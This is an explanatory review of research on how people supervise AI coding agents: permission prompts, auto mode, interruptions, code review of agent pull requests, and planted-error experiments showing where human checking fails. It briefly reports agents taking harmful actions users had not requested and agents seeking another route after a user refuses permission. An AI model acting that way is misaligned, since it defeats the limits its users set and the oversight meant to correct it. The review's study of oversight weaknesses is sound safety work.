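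Many users also turn off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A narrow rule can improve supervision by removing harmless requests, which leaves the user more attention for the rest. But most of these rules were broad. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run freely, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

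Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out whether people notice a dangerous request. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

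The drop from 17% to 5% fits habituation or fading attention, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people at different points. Those who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest from the start. For example, 17% of testers might read every prompt and always stop a dangerous command, while the others never do. Because careful reading takes time, the careful testers might be only a quarter as likely to reach 50 prompts. They would then make up about 5% of those who did, and the catch rate would fall to 5% without anyone becoming less careful. A difference that large probably doesn't explain the whole decline, but it could explain part of it.

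The overall rate of 13.6% may also be lower than it would be in ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do any damage. A developer would be more likely to react to a command that named their own company's customer database. On the other hand, people often take more care when they know someone is watching, and even so the testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

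Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 of the 910 that testers had approved. That comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often auto mode would have blocked safe ones. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The company's safety system had already flagged all of these sessions, so the percentages don't show how common such harm is in ordinary use. The system may also flag the two kinds of session for different reasons.

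Outside Anthropic, most evidence on approvals is self-reported. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar things: "So after that, I stopped caring." Still, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more carefully at risky requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Anthropic's testers were different people, but their results give reason to doubt that people stay this careful through a long run of prompts.

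Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust or preference. Users may click "allow" because they are tired, in a hurry or used to the prompt. A product that used those clicks to decide what to allow in future could permanently allow actions that a user approved only because they were tired.

### Interrupting a running agent

Users who stop approving individual actions can still watch the agent and interrupt it when it goes wrong. The main evidence that experienced users do this is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about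 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work Claude does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

Anthropic's favourable reading is that experienced users adopt a better strategy. New users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse a bad step beforehand. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs correcting. On this view, users don't have to approve every action as long as they can intervene when it matters, and experience may help them notice problems sooner.

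If people interrupt more because they no longer see prompts, interruptions should be concentrated in sessions with automatic approval. The loss of prompts is unlikely to explain the whole rise, though. The overall interruption rate goes from 5% to 9% of turns as automatic approval goes from 20% to 40% of sessions. If both kinds of session have the same number of turns, and the interruption rate depends only on whether automatic approval is on, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns without it and 21% with it to produce that rise. A gap that wide is hard to believe, so something else about experienced users or their work probably differs too.

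One possible explanation, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that experienced users attempt harder tasks that need more human input. Anthropic also found more interruptions on complex tasks. The company notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the move to automatic approval may just be users finding a setting they already wanted.

The experienced users were also unusual. Anthropic published the analysis on 18 February 2026 and included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day, including weekends. Heavy use is common among Claude Code users, who average 20 hours a week with the tool according to a later Anthropic analysis. But people who average five sessions a day may have been more willing to let the agent run from the beginning. Researchers would need to follow the same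 users from their first session to their 750th to separate the effect of experience from differences that were there at the start.

The reasons people interrupt also weaken the favourable reading. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Other users already had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they needed (5%). Users could interrupt for most of these reasons without noticing a dangerous action.

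Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% said they had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Such commands may be rarer than misunderstandings, but a user can still be good at keeping an agent on task and have had little practice at stopping it from doing harm.

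Interruptions are a useful safeguard only if they come at the right moments. If five of 100 turns are heading for serious trouble, a user who interrupts nine turns and stops four of the bad ones is supervising well, while one who interrupts nine at random will stop, on average, fewer than one of the five. Both have an interruption rate of 9%. Timing also matters within a turn. A command that deletes a folder can finish in less than a second, so a user who didn't see it coming could only prevent the next mistake.

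It is also uncertain how closely people watch. *From Watching to Steering* describes a tool that displays an agent's steps as a tree. Participants in that 2026 study usually started from the conversation, found the part they had a question about and looked at the details there. They did not follow the whole record. Their approach is a sensible way to answer a question, but a user who doesn't suspect a problem would have no reason to use it.

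*SWE-chat*, by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues at Stanford University (2026), allows a partial check on Anthropic's figures. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their work with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent had written. The rate stayed stable over the months of the study, while the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the code rose from under 20% to over 50%. If people interrupted more as they handed over more work, the overall rate should probably have risen. But the study measured this trend by calendar date, not by each user's experience, and new users kept joining, so it doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's result.

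Users in these sessions objected to finished turns about ten times as often as they stopped the agent midway. After about 46% of prompts, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. Presenting a finished plan made up only 0.1% of the agent's actions but came just before 14.7% of interruptions. This pattern agrees with the high rejection rate for plans in Anthropic's August study and suggests that many interruptions are decisions about what to build.

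The frequent objections show that these users were paying attention to results, but the sample probably overstates how often people supervise this way. It contains early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, and it may miss sessions whose output the user abandoned. In addition, a language model labelled the objections, and some of its labels may be wrong.

Fewer interventions can also be a good sign, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less correction. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic thus interprets both more interruptions among customers and fewer interventions among staff favourably. Either interpretation may be right, but if both a rise and a fall can be good signs, we can't tell from the count alone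 whether people are supervising well.

### Reviewing finished work

Developers and AI agents can submit changes to a shared project as a pull request, which someone else often reviews before the project accepts it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined how people's reviews of agents' pull requests changed with practice. They analysed 11,429 reviews from public projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. The reviews covered about seven months of 2025 and came from 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin.

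The researchers sorted the reviews into ten groups, from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest.

| Measure | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Comments fell by 22% as approvals rose. Approval rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%, when Yu and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each person's reviews. Among the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% less approving, and 20% stayed the same.

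In projects that received pull requests from both agents and humans, approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers therefore did not become more lenient towards all code. These figures are monthly averages, and the researchers could not compare the same individuals over time because too few had enough reviews in both periods.

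Yu and colleagues offer three explanations:

- **Calibration.** Reviewers see that the agents' code is usually good and reasonably become readier to approve it.
- **Workload.** Reviewers have a growing backlog, so requests wait longer and reviewers eventually resolve their doubts by approving.
- **Habituation.** After many good experiences, reviewers inspect less and approve by reflex.

The second explanation fits the delay before a review, which rose from a median of 3.9 hours in people's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. That delay includes all the time a request spends waiting, so the increase doesn't mean that anyone spent longer reading the code.

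Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, possibly combined with a heavier workload, mainly because comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most. They argue that better calibration alone would have led these reviewers to approve more but inspect just as thoroughly.

But comments are a poor measure of how closely reviewers read the code. A reviewer may read every line of a good pull request and have nothing to say, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. The share of reviews that only commented, without approving the code or requesting changes, fell from about 61% in the earliest tenth to about 52% in the latest. When a reviewer approves a request that they would once have only commented on, the number of comments is likely to fall even if they read it just as closely.

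The study does not measure code quality, which would be needed to distinguish between these explanations. The table shows two ways approval could have risen from 28% to 42%, assuming for simplicity that reviewers approve all sound code and reject any code in which they notice a fault.

| Situation | Faulty requests per 100 | Faults caught | Requests approved | Faulty requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
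| Early reviews | 80 | 72 | 28 | 8 |
| Later, better code and equal care | 64 | 58 | 42 | 6 |
| Later, same code and less care | 80 | 58 | 42 | 22 |

The reviewer refuses 58 requests in both later cases, but lets through slightly fewer faults than before in the first and nearly three times as many in the second. Approval rates don't show this difference, but a count of faults that surfaced after approval could.

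Yu and colleagues have some indirect evidence that better code is not the whole explanation. Agents' pull requests did not get smaller over time, so the later ones were probably not much easier to review. A reviewer's accumulated experience also predicted approval better than the date did, whereas a general improvement in the agents should have affected new and experienced reviewers alike. But the code a person reviews can improve as that person gains experience, even if the agent stays the same. Someone who has reviewed 50 pull requests from an agent may have written better instructions for it, or learned to give it only the tasks it does well.

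Review logs also don't record how much of a person's working day goes into checking. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. The 95 who answered both times rated how AI assistants changed the time they spent on six tasks, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more), with 3 meaning no change.

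The average for designing, writing and reorganising code fell from 2.51 to 2.40, while the average for reviewing, testing and debugging rose from 2.77 to 2.92. Neither change was significant by itself, but the gap between the two averages grew significantly, from 0.26 to 0.53. Vella and Blincoe describe this as a shift from creation to verification. They propose the name "supervisory engineering work" for directing an assistant, evaluating its output and correcting its errors.

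Work can shift towards verification without an increase in checking. The average rating for the three verification tasks was still just under 3, so these engineers thought they spent slightly less time on them than they would without AI. Checking became a larger share of their work mainly because they spent less time writing code. Vella and Blincoe suggest that these ratings may not include all checking, since engineers who judge a suggestion while writing code may not think of that as reviewing or testing.

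Between the two surveys, 40% of respondents raised their rating for time spent reviewing code and 23% lowered it. One engineer recalled using the tools "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking" six months earlier. Another said AI had increased the time spent asking whether code was correct, secure and easy to maintain. Maintenance was the top concern of 3% of respondents in the first survey and 19% in the second, so some of them may have started looking for a kind of fault they had previously ignored.

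The survey measured how people thought they spent their time, not how many errors they caught. Of the first-round participants, 40% did not complete the second round, and 82% of those who completed it had changed their combination of tools in between. The answers also predate many of today's more independent agents. They come from the start of a move from writing code to supervising it, when most users still saw each suggestion as it appeared.

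### Whether one form of supervision makes up for another

People who stop reading approval prompts might compensate by reviewing the finished code more carefully. The usage data above can't test this, because each dataset covers one or two kinds of supervision and doesn't link them to the same person's other habits. Wu and colleagues asked the same developers about both approvals and code review.

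About half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The same person can therefore review code carefully and approve actions carelessly. But if people were simply moving their effort from approvals to code review, we would expect careful reviewers to be more careless about approvals than the others, and they were not.

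This measure can count developers as careless even when they have a good reason for skipping close review. For example, the 61% includes someone who approves internet access without close review but reads every request to delete a file. The share of developers who often approved an action without close review was highest for access to the internet or other connected tools, at 36%, and lowest, though still 21%, for reading passwords or other sensitive files.

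Developers who gave agents more freedom did not seem to compensate by reviewing the remaining requests more closely. In 48 of 77 combinations of a development activity and a type of action, greater autonomy was associated with more frequent approval without close review. Autonomy was not significantly linked to the use of safeguards, such as restricting which files an agent can reach. Wu and colleagues conclude that approval requests may get the least scrutiny where developers delegate the most.

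Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers much more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise only because frequent users hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The survey can't show the cause, but developers who had heard of incidents may also have been more honest about their own habits.

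All these answers are self-reports from volunteers, and Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicated, rushed or otherwise unreliable. The survey took place only once, so it compares people with different habits and doesn't track how anyone changed over time.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines of a file have changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or requests to read sensitive files without close review. General care in reviewing code had no such association, so the habit of looking at specific changes may matter more than being a careful person. A diff often gives the reviewer something more concrete to examine than a permission prompt that shows only a command.

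## Which patterns of trust and checking precede missed errors

Usage data on coding agents show that people approve more and comment less as they gain experience, but the data don't measure how many errors people miss. Researchers need to know where the errors are to link a habit to a missed one, so in *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that delivered some mistakes prepared in advance.

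### Silent and visible mistakes in the same session

Each participant completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. For each task, they asked the agent to write one function, and the agent edited the file directly. Participants had to pass a set of automatic checks before handing in their work. In each round, one function was correct, one contained a silent mistake that passed the checks, and one contained a visible mistake that failed them and came with a comment pointing out the problem.

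The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

One task was to add up each member's charges and refunds. The silent mistake was to ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant who entered a charge of $50 and a refund of $50 would have seen a total of $50 instead of zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed the problem.

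Code from real agents can also pass its tests and still be wrong. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested agents as they extended software in stages. After a stage failed hidden tests, agents missed the earlier error 94.9% of the time. Even when an agent's own tests targeted every stated criterion, the code failed the hidden tests in 45% of stages.

Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 10 of 36 silent mistakes in the first round. They then saw the results of their first three solutions, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35. The table shows their progress on the silent mistakes.

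| Step | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Produced evidence that revealed the mistake | 41.7% | 57.1% |
| Recognised the mistake | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Fixed the mistake, by any route | 27.8% | 51.4% |

Nearly everyone did some extra checking in both rounds, so a count of who checked would have shown no improvement. But in round two, participants changed what they checked and more often understood the result. In round one, they produced evidence of the mistake in 15 cases but recognised that evidence in only 11. In round two, they recognised it in 19 of 20 cases.

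Participants may have improved because they saw their results, but all of them saw their results, so practice could also explain the improvement. One participant said the results suggested there might be "a trap in the questions". Users in ordinary work seldom get a report of the errors they have just missed, so the second-round figure may be too optimistic. But another participant said the tasks felt low stakes, and people might check their own projects more carefully.

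### Skill, confidence and time

Participants who rated themselves as more skilled in Python fixed a larger share of silent mistakes. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1%, and advanced programmers 57.1%, though these percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This counts against the idea that people learn to supervise agents just by using them often, though a study of 36 people could miss a modest benefit.

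Whether participants fixed a mistake depended even more on which mistake it was. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund mistake, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes.

After each task, participants rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they had failed to fix a silent mistake. But they were about as confident when they had fixed the mistake. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.30 after a fix and 4.12 after a miss.

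Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went to repairing the mistake and running the checks again, so another five minutes of reading would not necessarily have exposed the mistakes they missed.

Participants also spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed the mistake, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during these pauses, which would support the idea that careful review takes time. Eye movement and heart rate did not reliably distinguish mistakes that participants fixed from those they missed.

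Time spent on a task was a poor indicator of how well participants caught mistakes. They spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the scheduling task and caught 8% of the mistakes, but spent 6.1 minutes on the refund task and caught 75%. Flagging every review under seven minutes would have flagged many of the successful ones.

Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and this was more informative than confidence. Sixteen people caught one silent mistake and missed the other. On a five-point scale, they rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher for the task where they caught the mistake. But they gave the ratings afterwards, and finding a mistake may have convinced them that they had checked well.

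### Whether a visible failure keeps people alert

In preliminary interviews for the same study, one AI user said an assistant had cited an article that didn't exist. Discovering this "snapped me out of it," the user said, and reminded them to verify things. If this alertness fades, people should be more likely to miss an error when they haven't seen one for a while.

The programming experiment offers some evidence that people fix fewer silent mistakes when a correct task follows a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent mistakes that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.046) in a test that treated each participant's results as a single unit.

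The second figure comes from only six people. If they had fixed one more mistake, the result would have been 2 of 11, and a standard test of the two proportions would give p ≈ 0.14. The published counts also differ by one. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants fixed 40% of the silent mistakes that followed a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35, but 12 and 1 add up to 13.

The two groups also differed in other ways. Only two of the six programming tasks appeared in both, and some mistakes were far harder to find than others. The difference remained significant when adjusted for each task's average difficulty, but those averages came from only 11 or 12 attempts per task. The six people with a correct task in between always encountered the silent mistake at the end of a round, when they may have been tired, while half of the other group encountered it in the middle.

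Fading alertness also can't easily explain why the second figure was as low as 9%. Participants who met the silent mistake before the visible one in each round fixed 39% of the silent mistakes. If a visible failure makes people more alert for a short time, their success rate should later fall back to about 39%. Chance or harder tasks probably account for some of the gap. The 39% is also an imperfect baseline, because by the second round these participants had already seen a visible failure in the first.

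Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems right, and a driving experiment gives it some indirect support. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a simulated self-driving car with a tablet for watching videos. On the last of three drives, the car twice swerved towards the next lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers watched the road more as soon as a failure began and less as soon as it ended, but their trust took longer to recover. So a user may go back to checking an assistant as little as before while still saying they distrust it. However, the experiment did not measure whether drivers missed a later hazard.

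### How strong the evidence is for each warning sign

People who manage or study human oversight want to predict when someone is about to miss an error. The table summarises the evidence for six possible warning signs.

| Possible warning sign | Do studies link it to actual misses? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rises while effort falls | No, only to less recorded activity | Better work from the agent would produce the same pattern |
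| A long run of prompts | Yes, in one large experiment | It compared different people within single sessions |
| A long time since the last visible failure | Only weakly | The key comparison included six people |
| Short review time | Yes, in two small studies | Catching an error itself takes time |
| Steady high confidence | It accompanies misses, but also catches | It hardly distinguishes between them |
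| Trust that no longer responds to errors | Not tested | A well-informed user's trust may also be steady |

**A long run of prompts** is the pattern with the best evidence of preceding missed errors. In Anthropic's experiment, hired testers caught a much smaller share of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts than early in a session. The experiment measured actual misses, and a supervisor could count the prompts before the dangerous one arrived.

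**Rising approval with falling effort** is supported by more data but has a weaker link to errors. Yu and colleagues found this pattern in code reviews, but could not tell from the reviews which approved code was faulty. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) analysed the same reviews and found that the wording of comments gave no earlier warning. Comments stayed about as varied and technical as before, and about as likely to ask for a change. Approval rates rose gradually, with no sudden jump that could serve as an alarm. A computer model that compared the overall meaning of comments could detect some change in individual reviewers' style, but such a change does not show that a reviewer missed an error.

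*To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on approval. In the study, 55 programming students used a tool that suggested one line of code at a time and occasionally offered a deliberately wrong one, such as subtracting from a counter when the student needed to add to it. Students who accepted more suggestions by pressing the Tab key also accepted more of the wrong ones. The correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean that students ranked in the same order on both measures.

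Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a student who accepts every suggestion also accepts every wrong one, and the overall acceptance rate included the planted wrong lines. An accepted wrong line also didn't necessarily stay in the finished program, since some students may have accepted lines quickly and then run the code to test them. Students who accepted more wrong lines did only slightly worse on the final task (a correlation of −0.17).

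**Short review time** had a weaker link to misses in the same study. Students who looked at suggestions for longer before acting tended to accept fewer wrong ones, with a correlation of −0.26. This measure stops when the student first responds, so it avoids one problem with Dissanayake and colleagues' task times, which include time spent on repairs. But a short review may also reflect expertise, since an expert may need little time to reject a bad line.

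**Steady high confidence** is common whether or not people are right. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge assertions, lines of code that raise an error if a program's result breaks a stated rule. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both kinds.

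Whether that much confidence is reasonable depends on how often the AI is wrong. Half of the assertions in the experiment were incorrect, so when programmers called an assertion correct, they were right about 59% of the time. With the same judgment, they would have been right about 93% of the time if only one in ten assertions had been incorrect. A supervisor who knows only that a reviewer is always confident can't tell whether that confidence is reasonable.

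Researchers have not tested whether **trust that no longer responds to errors** predicts missed errors. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire on complacency, cites earlier work in which people with higher trust monitored automation less effectively, but that evidence concerns the level of trust, not whether it changes after errors. Steady trust isn't necessarily complacency. A user with a long record of success may reasonably change their trust very little after one error, and the disbelievers in Guo and Yang's experiment had steady trust because it was always low.

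A rating can also stay steady while checking improves. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, on tasks with silent mistakes, participants' average confidence in their own solutions barely changed between rounds, from 4.17 to 4.09, while the share of mistakes they fixed nearly doubled. This rating didn't measure trust in the agent, but a trust rating could mislead in the same way.

### Why the approval rate says so little

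If 1 in every 100 approval prompts is dangerous, a perfect reviewer refuses that one and approves the other 99, while a reviewer who never reads the prompts approves all 100. Their approval rates differ by only one percentage point.

More generally:

approval rate = (share of prompts that are safe × share of safe prompts approved) + (share of prompts that are dangerous × share of dangerous prompts approved)

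The table applies this to 1,000 prompts, ten of them dangerous.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Dangerous prompts approved |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 99% | 0 |
| Catches half of the dangerous prompts and refuses no safe ones | 99.5% | 5 |
| Never reads and approves everything | 100% | 10 |
| Catches nine in ten dangerous prompts but also refuses 2% of safe ones | 97.1% | 1 |
| Refuses 3% of prompts at random | 97% | About 10 |

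The last two reviewers have almost the same approval rate, though one catches nearly every danger and the other almost none. Claude Code users' rate of 97% is consistent with either. A reviewer's approval rate could also rise because they stopped refusing safe requests by mistake, which would be an improvement.

An unbroken run of approvals isn't much more informative. If each prompt has a 1% chance of being dangerous, a run of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no dangerous prompts, in which case a perfect reviewer would approve all 100. If only 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, that chance rises to about 90%.

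The approval rate is more useful for judging reviewers when dangerous requests are common. Suppose an automatic filter approves routine requests and sends a person only the doubtful ones, of which one in five is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 80% and a careless one 100%, a gap large enough to notice. But a supervisor would need to know how many of the requests were dangerous before deciding that a reviewer who approved 85% was doing badly.

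Refusal counts can also overstate how much harm people prevent. Salerno and colleagues point out that agents look for another way to do something after a user refuses permission. One interviewee who had refused several requests couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the intended limit. In a log, each refusal would look like a successful intervention even if the agent later did the same thing another way.

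### Why researchers need planted errors

To calculate what share of errors people catch, researchers need to know how many there were, but ordinary records leave out errors that nobody has noticed. Suppose a reviewer rejects five faulty changes and users later report five more that the reviewer approved. The reviewer seems to have caught half, but if another ten faults remain undiscovered, the true figure is a quarter. The undiscovered faults are also likely to be the hardest to notice, so the records make human checking look better than it is.

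Agreement between several reviewers doesn't solve this problem. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an earlier experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, individual students missed 51.1% of those images on average. Majority votes by groups of seven missed even more, because most individuals were making the same mistake. Researchers could detect these misses only because experts had already established the right answers.

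When researchers plant errors, they know the right answer and can choose when a person sees each error. Many countries already require something similar in airport security. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a system that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real luggage and tells screeners when they have found one. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training. So an employer can measure misses during ordinary work, at least when the errors are easy to insert and harmless.

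Planted errors can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. The same paper reports that when experimenters added extra targets to a search task, people found more of the real targets, provided the added ones looked like them. A developer who sees a fake dangerous command every day may therefore catch more real ones than a developer who never sees fakes. The measured catch rate would then overestimate how many real ones developers catch without the fakes.

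The catch rate also depends heavily on which errors the researchers choose. Catch rates for the silent mistakes in Dissanayake and colleagues' study ranged from 8% to 75%, even though the pilot study had given no sign of such a difference. Their participants were looking for faults in a short function, while Anthropic's testers had to notice a dangerous command in a permission prompt, so the participants' higher catch rate doesn't show that they were more careful.

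Measuring precisely how often one person catches errors would take many planted errors. If someone catches five of ten, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. To reliably detect a fall from 50% to 30%, researchers would need about 90 planted errors before the fall and another 90 after it. Few people could see that many without becoming suspicious. Researchers can instead show a few errors to each of many people, but this shows how the group changes, not whether a particular person has stopped checking.

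### What researchers have not tested over months

None of these studies measured missed errors over months of use. Vella and Blincoe's study lasted for months but relied on what engineers said about their own work. The code-review data also cover months, but they don't include the faults that reviewers let through. The studies that did measure misses lasted for one session. Hutchison and colleagues' students had an hour for their task, and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants completed six short ones.

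Researchers therefore don't know whether a change in someone's habits predicts their next missed error. A developer who starts approving faster in March might miss more errors in April, or might have learned which requests are safe. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same developers for months, plant a few harmless errors at unpredictable times, and record how each person was behaving before every error. They would also need to compare each person with their own earlier behaviour, because otherwise a skilled reviewer who has always worked quickly would look careless.

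The effect of a visible failure also needs a longer test. The longest gap Dissanayake and colleagues examined was one correct task, lasting a few minutes. In real work, a developer might go weeks between obvious failures. Researchers could vary that gap at random and use the same silent mistakes each time, so that differences in difficulty couldn't be confused with a loss of alertness.

If later models make subtler mistakes, people could catch a smaller share of them without becoming less careful. To tell whether the mistakes or the users have changed, a study could give the same planted errors to experienced users and newcomers at each stage. If both groups catch a smaller share of a new model's real errors but the same share of the planted ones, the real errors have probably become harder to catch.

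The kind of oversight that most needs testing may also change before a long study ends. Claude Code's auto mode already removes most approval prompts, returning to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. The evidence on long runs of prompts comes from people who saw dozens in a session. Someone who sees one prompt a week might read it carefully because it is unusual, or approve it at once because the agent has done well all week. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes monitoring reviewers for low-quality approvals, but the evidence so far doesn't show which approvals such a monitor should flag in either case.

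## Ways to keep human checking effective

Flagging careless approvals helps only if someone can make later approvals more careful, and the best way to do that should depend on why the person was careless. Giving people a reason to doubt the assistant may help those who trust it too much, but not those who have stopped reading after 60 prompts or who never learned to read the code.

### Adjusting the help to the user's trust

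In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested the assistant mentioned earlier, which adapts its reasons to how much a person trusts it. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw the assistant's answer and stated confidence, gave a final answer, learned the right answer, and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Members of the public answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for invented patients. Most of the experiments used a simulated assistant that was right 64% or 71% of the time.

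When the assistant made no adjustment, people's trust after one problem predicted what they did on the next. When the assistant disagreed with a doctor's first answer and was wrong, doctors with high trust switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 8% for the rest. When the assistant was right, doctors with low trust rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest.

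In the adjusted version, people who rated their trust below 5 saw three or four sentences supporting the next answer, and people who rated it above 8 saw one or two reasons why the next answer might be wrong. These reasons reduced overreliance among people with high trust by 10–23%, depending on the task, without a corresponding increase in right answers rejected. Giving reasons against every answer worked less well. When the assistant was overconfident, people with high trust did worse with reasons against every answer than with no reasons at all, perhaps because they had stopped examining reasons that always appeared.

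The approach also worked with a real language model, a small version of Llama 3.1, in a test with 60 people. At high trust, people whose first answer differed from the model's wrong answer still switched to it 42.4% of the time, down from 56.4%. The comparison covers only moments when trust was very high or very low, and the extra reasons may have changed who reached those moments.

A ten-second wait before the final answer, with no reasons given, also reduced overreliance when trust was high. Some of the benefit may therefore come from slowing people down.

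The method needs to know how much the user trusts the assistant, and here people rated their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of right and wrong answers instead, but their best estimate had a correlation of only about 0.5 with people's ratings and often missed moments of high trust. High trust can also be justified. If an assistant is right 98% of the time, raising doubts whenever the user's trust is high would mostly call correct answers into question.

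### Experiencing failures in training

Warning people that a system can fail seems to do little by itself. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared a warning about an automated aid with direct experience of its failures. The researchers analysed results from 23 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The aid raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid also failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten faults in training.

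The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed two faults and, at the end, gave one wrong diagnosis.

| Error by the aid | Failed to stop it, warned only | Failed to stop it, warned and experienced failures |
|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Experiencing failures in training made a large difference to how students responded to the first missed alarm, even in such a small group. By the second missed alarm, the students who had only been warned had caught up, because they had now seen a failure too. Training therefore let students learn from a failure that did no harm, which is valuable if the first real failure could be serious.

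However, the students became more careful only about the kind of failure they had seen. Those who had seen missed alarms watched the system more closely between alarms but checked diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, the aid gave wrong diagnoses in training. People then checked diagnoses more but did not monitor more between alarms. By analogy, a developer who has practised on code that fails its tests may be no better prepared for an agent that deletes the wrong folder. A course would need to include each kind of failure that matters.

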